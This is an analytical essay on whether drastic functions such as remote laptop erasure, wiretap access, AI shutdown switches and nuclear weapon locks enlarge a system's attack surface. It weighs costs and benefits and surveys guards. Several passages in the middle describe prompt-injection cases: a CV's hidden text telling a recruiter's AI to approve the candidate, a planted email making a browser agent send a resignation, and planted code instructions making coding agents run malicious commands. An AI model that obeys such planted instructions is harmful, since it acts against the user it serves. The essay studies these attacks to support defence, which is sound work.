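# Does building harmful-action capabilities into AI systems enlarge their attack surface?

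## What an attack surface is, and how a drastic function changes it

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can reach and misuse it, weighted by the damage each allows and the effort it takes. Engineers generally try to keep it small. But some systems have a harmful-action capability, a function that does serious, hard-to-reverse harm and that their builders intend only for rare legitimate use. Examples include commands that remotely erase a phone, stop a car's engine, or shut down an AI service. The function sits idle nearly all the time, and during that time only an attacker might have a use for it.

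An office might use an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act through software tools, to read and sort incoming email and draft replies. The office has 400 laptops, and employees sometimes lose one and report it by email, often late in the evening when nobody in the IT department is at work. So the IT department gives the agent another tool, which lets it use a laptop's serial number to order the company's device-management service to erase the disk.

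### Skill, authority and readiness

An agent's "capability" can mean its skill or its authority, which is what it has the permission and the connections to do. The IT department added authority. The underlying model probably had the skill already, since the commands for erasing a managed laptop are in public documentation and a language model can write one out on request. Readiness to act is separate from both. The model's developers may have trained it to erase a laptop as soon as a message reports a theft, or to wait until a person confirms.

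A model can have some of the skill, readiness and authority to act without having all three. With skill and readiness but no authority, it sends its command and gets an error message, whereas a model that has authority but isn't ready to act usually declines. Because it doesn't always decline, it matters which of the three a designer relies on. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that training a model never to do something yields only a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs the model meets. If a check correctly refuses 99% of the time, attackers can look for the other 1%. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes both kinds of protection in ChatGPT. Most known attempts to make it leak a user's secrets fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. If an attempt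 does persuade the model, separate software looks for the secret in the outgoing data and either asks the user about the transfer or blocks it.

"Capability" also has an older technical sense. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A capability in this sense grants authority and has nothing to do with skill.

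### Measuring the surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft wanted to know whether a new version of Windows was safer than the old one. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing counted opportunities for attack rather than known bugs, because the bug that matters may be one that nobody has found. They counted twenty features that attackers tend to exploit, such as open network connections, guest accounts and background services, and sorted them along three dimensions: the programs and data an attacker aims for or uses on the way, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights that apply. The attack surface is larger when those rights are more generous.

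Their weights show how much a service's rights can matter. A background service that Windows does not start by default counts for 0.4. If the same service runs with administrator rights, it counts for 1.3, even though nobody has opened a new connection to it. The numbers come from Howard's expert judgement, so they are only approximate.

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a definition that does not need a Windows expert. A system's attack surface consists of its entry points (routines that receive data from outside), its exit points (routines that send data out), its channels, and its untrusted data, meaning stored items such as files that both the system and an attacker can touch. Each item gets a weight:

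weight = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the item. In practice, Manadhata and Wing estimate it for a routine from the privileges the routine runs with. Effort is the work needed to acquire the access rights that the item requires. They add up the weights separately for routines, channels and data, and compare two versions of a system on each total. Since nobody can predict which routine will have a flaw, they assume that every routine has one.

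Some evidence suggests that the resulting figure tracks real risk. Manadhata and Wing examined security patches in open-source programs, including Firefox, and found that most of them lowered the figure. They also mention worms that failed to infect versions of Windows with a reduced attack surface, though they call that evidence anecdotal.

Now apply this to the office agent. Email is a channel, and the routine that fetches messages is an entry point. Both were there before, and the erase tool gives outsiders no new place to put their data in. It does add an exit point, since the agent uses it to send commands to another system, and Manadhata and Wing prove that a system with an added entry or exit point, all else equal, is open to more potential attacks. I would be wrong, though, to

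stop the count there, because the heavier effect falls on the old entry point. The damage potential of the email routine depends on what an attacker can go on to do after getting control of it. A hostile email that could once spoil a draft reply can now lead to a blank disk. The effort is the same as before, since anyone can send an email. So the ratio goes up, and the surface would grow even if the list of items on it stayed the same.

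More recently, Iyer and Babu (2026) put numbers on this for AI agents in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They count the tools an agent can see at a given moment and weight each by risk: 0 for reading or searching, 1 for a reversible change such as saving a draft, and 4 for anything irreversible, such as deleting. An agent that searches mail, reads it and saves drafts scores 1. Adding an erase tool raises the score to 5. The 4 is a convention, chosen so that one irreversible step outweighs two reversible ones. Iyer and Babu consider only the ordering and the wide gap important.

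Manadhata and Wing acknowledge that sums like these handle drastic functions badly. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 gets a worse score than one with a single entry point of weight 999, although most people would feel safer with the first system. Manadhata and Wing expect such extremes to be rare in comparisons of similar systems, but an email assistant with an erase tool comes close to one.

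### More damage, new ways in, and motive

The erase tool mainly increases the damage an intruder can do after breaking in. Some drastic functions also add a new way in. If the IT department had put the tool behind its own password-protected web page on the open internet, that page would be a new channel, and an intruder who got through it might do much besides erasing laptops. OpenAI's engineers say an attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is something the system can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The erase tool adds a new sink to an office that already had a source.

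Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges its attack surface. That is probably true, but it puts a delete button in the same category as long-term memory, even though only the memory lets an attacker plant something today that takes effect weeks later.

A drastic function can also give attackers more motive. Someone with no interest in a mail-sorting assistant might attack one that can wipe 400 machines, for extortion or out of spite, and intruders have used remote-wipe functions against their owners before. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its browser agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it becomes more useful, but gives no figure for how many extra attacks this causes.

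### How an outsider gets to use the tool

The standard advice about authority is the rule of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as having every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats, but only the boarding agent can print the passenger list. The rule limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine afterward. It is harder to apply to AI agents because the job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of posting a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs only that page and its comment box, but nobody can know this until the user has typed the request. The erase tool raises a different problem. The rule would withhold it on nearly every day, but the agent can act at eleven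 at night because it has a standing permission, one that stays in force whether or not the present task needs it.

A program can also misuse its authority without containing any error. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to write to that file although the user did not, and it could not keep its own authority apart from the user's. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Hardy stresses that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when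 the company added the permission. His remedy was the ticket kind of capability, which requires a program to specify the authority it is using each time it opens a file.

Prompt injection does much the same to a language model. An attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a CV with a line of hidden text that orders a recruiter's AI tool to approve the candidate. David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely. Database software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text, whoever wrote the text before it. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked the company's browser agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted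 email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

One cannot simply forbid agents to take instructions from what they read. An agent summarising a problem report may find that it depends on another report and sensibly decide to read both. Christodorescu and colleagues say this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. In the office, the two are hard to tell apart. A message from outside that reads "my laptop was stolen, please erase it now" needs no hidden text to work as an attack, since it looks exactly like the messages the tool is meant to handle.

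David C estimates the stakes by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had the agent's tools directly. He passes on a rule of thumb that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, which would rule out the office's arrangement. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), from a group that publishes guidance on software security, is less strict. It traces this kind of trouble to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Applied to the office, that means asking whether a mail agent needs an erase tool, whether the tool must reach all 400 laptops, and whether it must run without a person's approval.

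### When the function is worth having

None of this settles whether the office should have the tool. A larger attack surface is a cost, and people accept costs for good enough reasons. A rough test is that building the function pays if

q × V > a × H + m

q is the yearly chance that a legitimate need arises and the function meets it, and V is the loss this averts. a is the yearly chance that an attacker gets to use the function, H is the harm this adds beyond what the attacker could already do, and m is the expected yearly harm from mistaken use with no attacker involved.

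Under those definitions, a lost laptop counts towards q only if the erase command reaches it in time and no slower remedy would have worked. If the disk is well encrypted, V may be close to zero. A stronger motive raises a, and more damage per break-in raises H. A new way in raises both, because it admits intruders who could not otherwise have entered or done any harm, so everything they do counts.

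Here is the test with invented numbers. Suppose that one year in ten a thief takes a laptop full of client files and the tool erases it in time, which saves the office $200,000. Then q × V is 0.1 × 200,000, or $20,000 a year. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of triggering the tool and would erase all 400 laptops, at $2,000 each in lost work and repairs. Then a × H is 0.01 × 800,000, or $8,000 a year. Mistakes, such as a mistyped serial number, cost another $2,000 a year on average. The tool is worth having, since it saves an average of $20,000 a year and costs $10,000. It stops being worth having if a rises above 2.25%, which is not a comfortable margin when the 1% estimate was a guess. An office that could not survive losing every laptop at once should also give that risk more weight than the $8,000 average suggests.

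People who would leave such functions out mostly dispute the values of a and q. They expect attackers to succeed more often than builders assume, and legitimate emergencies to occur less often. If an emergency occurs one year in a hundred, q × V falls to $2,000, and losses from mistakes alone are enough to offset that.

People who would build the function and guard it think they can reduce a, H and m. Suppose the device-management service refuses to erase more than one laptop a day, whatever the agent sends it, and someone notices the attack within three days. Then H is about $6,000, and the tool would pay even if an attacker succeeded every year.

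A third group disputes the size of H because it thinks the argument is about the wrong tool. If the agent already holds an administrator's login that can delete anything on any laptop, an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need an erase button. H is then close to zero, and leaving out the button gives almost no protection.

Most guards also lower q, on the other side of the inequality, because they take time. If a second person has to approve the erasure and doesn't read the request until Monday, a thief who took the laptop on Friday evening has had it all weekend, and that theft no longer counts towards q.

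## The view that such capabilities should be left out

If the office never builds the erase tool, a × H and m are both zero, however good the attackers are, because nobody can steal the tool or set it off by mistyping a serial number. A later owner of the company also can't order the IT department to use it in a way its builders would have refused, such as wiping the laptops of striking staff.

People worked out most of this case while arguing about wiretaps. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, argued that special access for the police "will open doors through which criminals and malicious nation-states can attack" the people the police want to protect. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who co-wrote that paper, had made a similar point in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007). He called built-in wiretap interfaces "inviting targets for abuse" and noted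 that they seem to get little technical scrutiny.

### Rarely used, rarely tested

The argument goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism, which is to keep a design small and simple. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed computer security students the original page more than forty years later. The principle applies to any engineering, but Saltzer and Schroeder stressed it for protection mechanisms because an error that opens an unwanted path into a system "will not be noticed during normal use", since ordinary users don't look for improper paths. Finding such an error requires inspecting the code line by line, which only works if there is little code.

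Faults in a drastic function can go unnoticed for longer than faults in most code. A broken login page brings complaints within minutes because hundreds of people log in every morning. An erase tool might run only twice a year. Few people would know what its logs should look like, and a fault could remain between emergencies, even though an attacker can call the function on any day.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed. One can extend the principle to treat leaving a capability out as the safest default, but Saltzer and Schroeder did not. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe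 defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. The shop still has the door, though, so the principle supports building a drastic function and locking it at least as well as it supports leaving it out.

If all 400 laptops take commands from the same service, an attacker who gets that service's credentials can erase them all at once. Abelson and colleagues worried about the keys in police-access schemes for the same reason, because a thief who got them "would enjoy the same privilege" as the police. Security engineers normally keep credentials that valuable offline or split them among several people, but the police wanted access quickly, which would make both precautions impractical. They would also be impractical for a tool that has to erase a laptop soon after it is stolen at eleven at night.

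### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls, and US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the government made public in 1993. It gave users a strong cipher that the police could get around, an arrangement that later became known as exceptional access. Clipper used a form of it called key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of each device's key.

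Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains the design. With each encrypted call, a chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the call's key in encrypted form (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) that let the receiver detect a false field. To listen in, the police intercepted the call and its field, then took the serial number to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one share of that chip's own key, and the two shares together unlocked the call's key. Users could not simply leave the field out, because the receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid one.

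Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T, got a sample device from the NSA and tested how well it enforced that last rule. The receiving chip did not have the sender's chip key, so it could verify only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed made-up fields to a chip and find one that passed after about that many tries. Anyone who sent that field with a message kept the full strength of the cipher and gave the police nothing they could use.

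The flaw let users evade police surveillance but did not let anyone eavesdrop. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, the government's reply of June 1994, quotes Blaze's own draft to that effect. It adds that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call, and that government researchers had known users could defeat the feature and had accepted this. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against a bill on AI shutdown functions, wrongly says the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor.

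Clipper is therefore good evidence that a rarely used function may fail when its owner needs it, which lowers q, but it is poor evidence about a, the chance that an attacker gets to use the function. Blaze thought the database of keys would be "a very attractive target", but this was probably never properly tested, because AT&T was the only company that ever sold a full product with the chip and the government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade.

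By 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were asking for exceptional access again, this time to messaging apps and smartphones. Abelson and colleagues replied in *Keys under doormats*. Besides the danger of concentrated keys, they objected that access would undo forward secrecy, the practice of discarding each session's key after use so that a later thief cannot read old messages. Their other main objection was complexity. Any new feature can interact with existing ones to create a weakness, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have had to build and test this one. Testing would also be harder than usual, since the police would use the feature in secret. They report that when the NSA examined telephone switches built for mandatory wiretapping, it found security problems in every switch submitted, though they don't say how switches without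 the feature would have done.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on switches made by Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain that Ericsson's wiretapping software had two parts. One ran in the switch and copied calls to a second line. The other was a management program where staff entered each court-approved request. An auditor could compare the two and find any tap that had no matching request. Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying part in its switches without the management program.

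In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of the switches. It altered 29 blocks of the switches' code, started taps directly, and sent copies of the calls to "shadow" mobile phones. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence and foreign affairs. The taps went on until March 2005 and came to light only because some text messages had failed to arrive. A Greek government agency fined Vodafone €76 million. Nobody had identified the intruders when Abelson and colleagues wrote about the case ten years later.

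The Vodafone case fits the argument for leaving such capabilities out almost exactly, because Vodafone had a function it had not ordered, did not use and did not monitor. It also seems to support the argument for keeping such functions under guard, since the complete package came with an audit that the intruders would have had to defeat as well. The intruders needed deep access to the switches before they could use the dormant code, so the code saved them work but was not how they got in.

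Sometimes the misuse comes from insiders. Abelson and colleagues report that between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists, apparently for money.

The largest case involves a 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone companies to build in a way to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had been inside the networks of companies including AT&T and Verizon. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests.

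Opponents of built-in access had expected a hack like this. Schneier, in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, recalled that the security community had opposed such backdoors for years, and the privacy group EPIC (2025) said the hack succeeded by exploiting the mandatory wiretap system. The FBI attributes less of the hack to the law. In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official says the intruders reached the wiretap systems but did not necessarily get in through them. At two of the companies, they explored other parts of the network first.

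The networks had many other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and then withheld for four years, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. Many of the break-ins would probably have happened without the 1994 law. The wiretap systems gave the intruders more to take, so they mainly raised H.

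Attackers also target the police side of such a system. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports a breach of the network the FBI uses to manage its wiretaps. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruders, whom officials suspect of links to China, likely saw the phone numbers of people under surveillance.

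### From exposed secrets to stopped machines

All these systems exposed secrets. An erase command or a remote engine stop instead takes away something people rely on or puts them in danger, so only part of the argument applies to it.

The argument about forward secrecy doesn't apply here, because a stolen escrow key can open years of old messages, while a stolen erase password can only do damage after it is stolen. Stealth also matters less. The Athens wiretaps went unnoticed for months because a copied call sounds normal to the people on the line, whereas staff would notice 400 blank laptops the next morning. An attacker may be able to use a drastic function only once before somebody disables it, though with a moving car one use is enough to cause serious harm. Abelson and colleagues were also concerned about thousands of police agencies in many countries holding keys, while the office has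 only one IT department.

The point about testing also applies here and is probably stronger. An engineer can tap a spare phone as often as she likes and can erase a spare laptop, but nobody will rehearse erasing all 400 laptops. The danger of a single credential for a whole fleet is the same, as is the conflict between acting fast and splitting the key.

Abelson and colleagues themselves extend their argument to safety by comparing exceptional access to a requirement that people on the ground be able to take control of any airliner. Such control might be desirable in a hijacking or if the pilot were suicidal, but they think the complexity and "massive risks" are so obvious that nobody takes such proposals seriously. The comparison suits a drastic function well, because the emergency is real and lives are at stake. However, they appeal to common sense and cite no accident or trial.

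### Leaving out the agent as well

*Friendly Fire*, a 2026 brief from the research institute AI Now, goes further and objects to AI agents themselves, not only to harmful-action capabilities. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested a use that developers advertise, having an agent check someone else's open-source code for security problems. They planted instructions in the code, and agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ran malicious commands on the computer of the person who had requested the check. Existing safeguards did not prevent this.

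Like David C, Milanov and Khlaaf trace prompt injection to the way language models work and conclude that no change to the model will fix it. Until that changes, they would keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. More generally, they advise against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. They don't consider human approval of each step enough, because people under time pressure come to trust the machine or tire of the prompts and click yes.

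One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but not how often attackers would succeed against a particular product, which a builder needs to know to estimate a. The conclusion also depends on the agent reading material from strangers. The office agent reads little else, so on AI Now's advice it should have neither the erase tool nor any other access to the laptops.

### The emergency is still there

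The main reply to this view is that leaving the function out doesn't resolve the emergency it was meant for. The thief, for example, still has the laptop and the client files. Comey added that if nobody designs access in advance, people will improvise it under pressure, as "a patchwork solution when law enforcement comes knocking after the fact". Schneier (2014), in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, relays legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's proposal to build weapons that their owner can disable if an enemy captures them. Without such a switch, an army may face its own weapons. One commenter on the piece asked how the army would stop the enemy from using the switch first.

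The harm from leaving a capability out depends on what else people can do in an emergency. Without Clipper, police could still do quite a lot. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when US police met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually get an unencrypted copy from a computer along the communication's route. This may have changed, since Comey was again warning of investigations reaching dead ends a few years later.

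T-Mobile also used no special function to expel Salt Typhoon, which it found in its network in 2024. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). They could do this because they knew where the machine was and could reach it, which is not true of a stolen laptop.

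## The view that they can be built if they are well guarded

People who would build drastic functions and guard them argue that some dangers, such as a stolen laptop, are foreseeable and that an improvised remedy would come too late. The US congressman Ted Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure".

Such functions are also already common. Lieu lists factories, subways, power grids and jet skis, as well as the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely after a theft. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times. On this view, the debate should mostly be about who can trigger a drastic function and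 under what conditions, rather than whether it should exist.

The factory precedent supports a bit less than it seems to. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard, a single human action triggers the emergency stop, and the stop overrides other functions. Designers can make the stop that easy to trigger because whoever presses the button is normally standing near the machine, and a false alarm may interrupt production for only a few minutes. The erase tool takes requests from anyone with an email account, and an erased disk may be impossible to recover, so its builders have to restrict access and limit damage by other means.

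Most guards hinder deliberate use as well as accidental use. Some construction machines, for example, have a collar around the red emergency stop button to prevent accidental presses, but the collar also gets in the way of someone who means to press it. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014) therefore rejects full collars in principle, unless tests show that a particular design is suitable.

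### What each guard blocks and how it fails

The office could begin by **keeping the trigger outside the agent**. The agent would only file requests, and the device-management service would apply its own rules to them, so an attacker who took over the agent with a hostile email could only file requests too. Google is doing something similar with its own engineers, replacing their direct access to live systems with tools that make only predictable changes. The separation fails if one stolen login gives access to both the agent and the service. The owner may also be unable to use the trigger when needed, because the link is down or the person who controls it is hard to find. Feldgoise and colleagues list how to find and contact that person among the things to settle before anyone orders an AI shutdown.

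**Two-person approval** stops a lone insider or an attacker who has stolen one account. It does much less against a convincing lie. If both approvers read the same email about a stolen laptop and neither phones the employee to check, the second approval adds almost nothing.

Permissions that expire make a stolen login useless on most days. An administrator might, for example, get a one-hour permission to erase laptops. But Microsoft warns in its guidance for Entra, its login service for organisations, that a company can lock itself out if it makes all its top administrator roles temporary, requires approval to activate them, and names no approvers. The service then relies on active administrators to approve requests, and there are none.

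Microsoft's remedy for the problem of expiring permissions is to keep at least two "break glass" accounts whose authority never expires, and to exempt them from any access policy that could block a sign-in. Microsoft protects these accounts instead by keeping their credentials in fireproof safes and using a login method that the ordinary administrator accounts don't use.

**Interlocks** allow a function to work only in a particular physical state. American nuclear warheads contain sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes expected in its intended use, according to *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017). Faking a missile flight is much harder than stealing a password. But where software passes on the sensor's reading, an attacker who controls the software can forge it, and some cars lacked interlocks that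 their specifications required. An interlock can also block the function in the emergency it was built for. For example, a remote engine stop that works only when the car is standing still is safe but cannot stop a runaway car.

**Requiring physical presence**, such as a key that someone must turn at the machine, shuts out anyone who is elsewhere and makes mass attacks slow. This protection fails when people leave the key in. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* describes a case in which attackers reached an industrial safety controller whose key had been left in. The office can't require someone to stand next to a stolen laptop. It could require an employee to plug a hardware key into a computer at headquarters, but no one is there at eleven at night.

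Delay and reversibility probably give the office its best trade-off between protection and risk. The service could lock a laptop at once and erase it a day later unless someone cancels. A thief would meet a locked screen within minutes. An attacker who locked all 400 laptops would disrupt work for a morning, but no files would be lost if staff noticed in time and could still cancel. This works because locking a stolen laptop provides most of the protection needed right away. It would not help much if the thief could get past the lock within a day.

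**Caps on the number of targets** lower H, as the limit of one erased laptop a day did for the office. EU rules similarly limit the controls of remote-controlled machinery, which may affect only the machine and the functions in question. A cap fails in a large emergency. If burglars take thirty laptops, the office needs a month to erase them, so it will want someone who can raise the cap, and an attacker will then go after that person's account.

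**Logging and drills** don't block anything by themselves. But a cap of one laptop a day helps only if someone soon notices the attack, and there is little reason to expect that unless somebody reads the logs. Microsoft wants an alert at every sign-in to a break-glass account, a review after every use, and a drill at least every 90 days. Drills partly answer the complaint that nobody tests rarely used functions. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that skips them may discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired.

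### Two approvers in numbers

Suppose an erasure needs two approvers, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each approver's account in a given year. If the two takeovers are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

They may well not be independent. If both approvers sign in through the same service, an attacker who takes over that service can pose as either of them. Give the service a 2% chance of compromise as well, and the total is back to slightly above 2%. Partial overlap also does a lot of damage. If one account compromise in ten comes from a cause that hits both people, such as a fake login page sent to the whole department, the chance becomes

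0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0023

or 0.23%, nearly six times the independent figure.

Both approvers must also be reachable when a laptop really is stolen. If each is reachable 95% of the time, again independently, both are reachable about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so about one genuine emergency in ten goes unanswered.

In the cost-benefit test, the unguarded tool was worth $20,000 a year in averted losses (q × V) and cost $8,000 a year in expected attacks (a × H). With two independent approvers, q × V falls to about $18,000. An attacker now needs both accounts, so a drops from 1% to at most 0.04%, and a × H drops to $320 or less. Requiring two approvers is worthwhile because the office gives up about $2,000 a year and saves nearly $7,700.

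The benefit of requiring approvers is easy to lose. With the shared login, the 2% ceiling is higher than the 1% the office started with, so the approvers may add no protection and still cost $2,000. Laptops also often go missing late in the evening. If each approver answers only 60% of the time at that hour, the office can respond to only 36% of its emergencies, and it loses $12,800 of benefit to save $7,700.

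So guards reduce q but also reduce a. How much a falls for a given reduction in q depends partly on how much money the office spends. If it trains three approvers, each available 95% of the time, and accepts approval from any two, it can respond to 99.3% of emergencies, and the chance that an attacker holds two of the accounts is about 0.12%. A single approver is worse on both counts, at 95% and 2%. Requiring two named people would make the office available less often, but an attacker would be only a third as likely to hold both accounts as to hold two of the three.

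All of this counts only stolen accounts. Honest approvers can also be fooled into allowing a disk to be wiped, and the assumption that they fail independently is least plausible in that case, because the same message fools them both.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across NATO Europe, some loaded on allied aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpit. At one airfield, American inspectors found that the only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy halted further shipments until there were plans to put locks on the weapons.

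The lock, a permissive action link or PAL, is a coded switch. In the early designs it interrupted the circuits that arm the weapon until someone entered the right number. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying PALs for all weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists what a lock might be for, starting with the technically easiest aim:

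- stopping one deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available hardware would give "probably decisive" protection against the deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Protecting a seized weapon would take more work, because a thief with enough time could bypass the lock. Later PALs dealt with this by permanently disabling the weapon if someone tampered with it or entered too many wrong codes, after which it had to go back to the factory. This gives a thief little reason to steal the weapon, but a saboteur who could never fire it might still be able to put it out of action. The guard therefore allows a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system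 unavailable to the people who rely on it.

Wiesner acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive from headquarters. He called this a communication and management problem, and pointed out that the government could release the numbers to American custodians in the field and return to the old state of readiness. This fallback is sensible, but the government would use it in a severe crisis, which is also when troops are most likely to use the weapons without authorisation.

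Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, and measures that help meet one requirement can make it harder to meet the other. For example, spreading launch authority to lower ranks makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but it gives more people the chance to launch by mistake or without orders. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", meaning it can't act when its owner needs it. He doesn't believe the dilemma has a permanent solution, and War on the Rocks reports that nuclear states have balanced the two requirements differently and shifted that balance back and forth over time.

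The same dilemma applies to any drastic function with a guard. "Never" means keeping a and m low, "always" means keeping q high, and each check on authority is one more thing that has to work in an emergency. The right balance depends on how much harm a wrongful use would do compared with a missed one. Nuclear planners have an unusual reason to lean towards "always", since an enemy who thinks a first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a motive to strike first. The office's erase tool doesn't need to deter anyone, so the office can tolerate more missed emergencies.

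### Eight zeros

The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command favoured "always" so strongly that it neutralised its own lock. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had coded locks installed on the Minuteman long-range missiles and considered them essential. Decades later Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, told him that the code had been eight zeros and that all the crews knew it. Their launch checklist included making sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) explains that the command worried much less about unauthorised launches than about the locks interfering with a wartime launch order.

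The Air Force later told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with two documents that make this denial hard to believe. The Air Force's own 1973 technical manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and a launch checklist has no step for entering anything else.

Another safeguard was a rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. According to Blair, crews routinely broke it by sleeping on shift, and the Air Force tolerated this. The two-approver calculation would treat the lock and the rule as independent. In practice, both failed for much the same reason: the organisation in charge of them found them a nuisance.

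The repair came in 1977, in large part to save money. The command wanted fewer crews, so each had to work longer hours, and one person was officially allowed to sleep. To compensate, the command removed the unlock code from the launch centre and had higher authority send it with the launch order. This safeguard of keeping the trigger outside is still in use. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an officer says that the codes for today's missiles come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

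### Do guards last?

Opponents of drastic functions can fairly say that guards usually end up like the eight zeros. A builder promises two approvers and an interlock, the approvers find the procedure tiresome, and a few years later the function is still there but the safeguards are gone. Feaver describes a similar "paradox of control," in which tighter restrictions by commanders give their subordinates more reason to set up work-arounds that the commanders may not know about.

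For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, Germany's accident insurers surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were disabled on 27.2% of factory machines, and permanently disabled on 10%. Movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were defeated most often, with 45.4% of respondents saying that people defeat them frequently or permanently. The figure was 14.9% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. About half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware that a safeguard was defeated.

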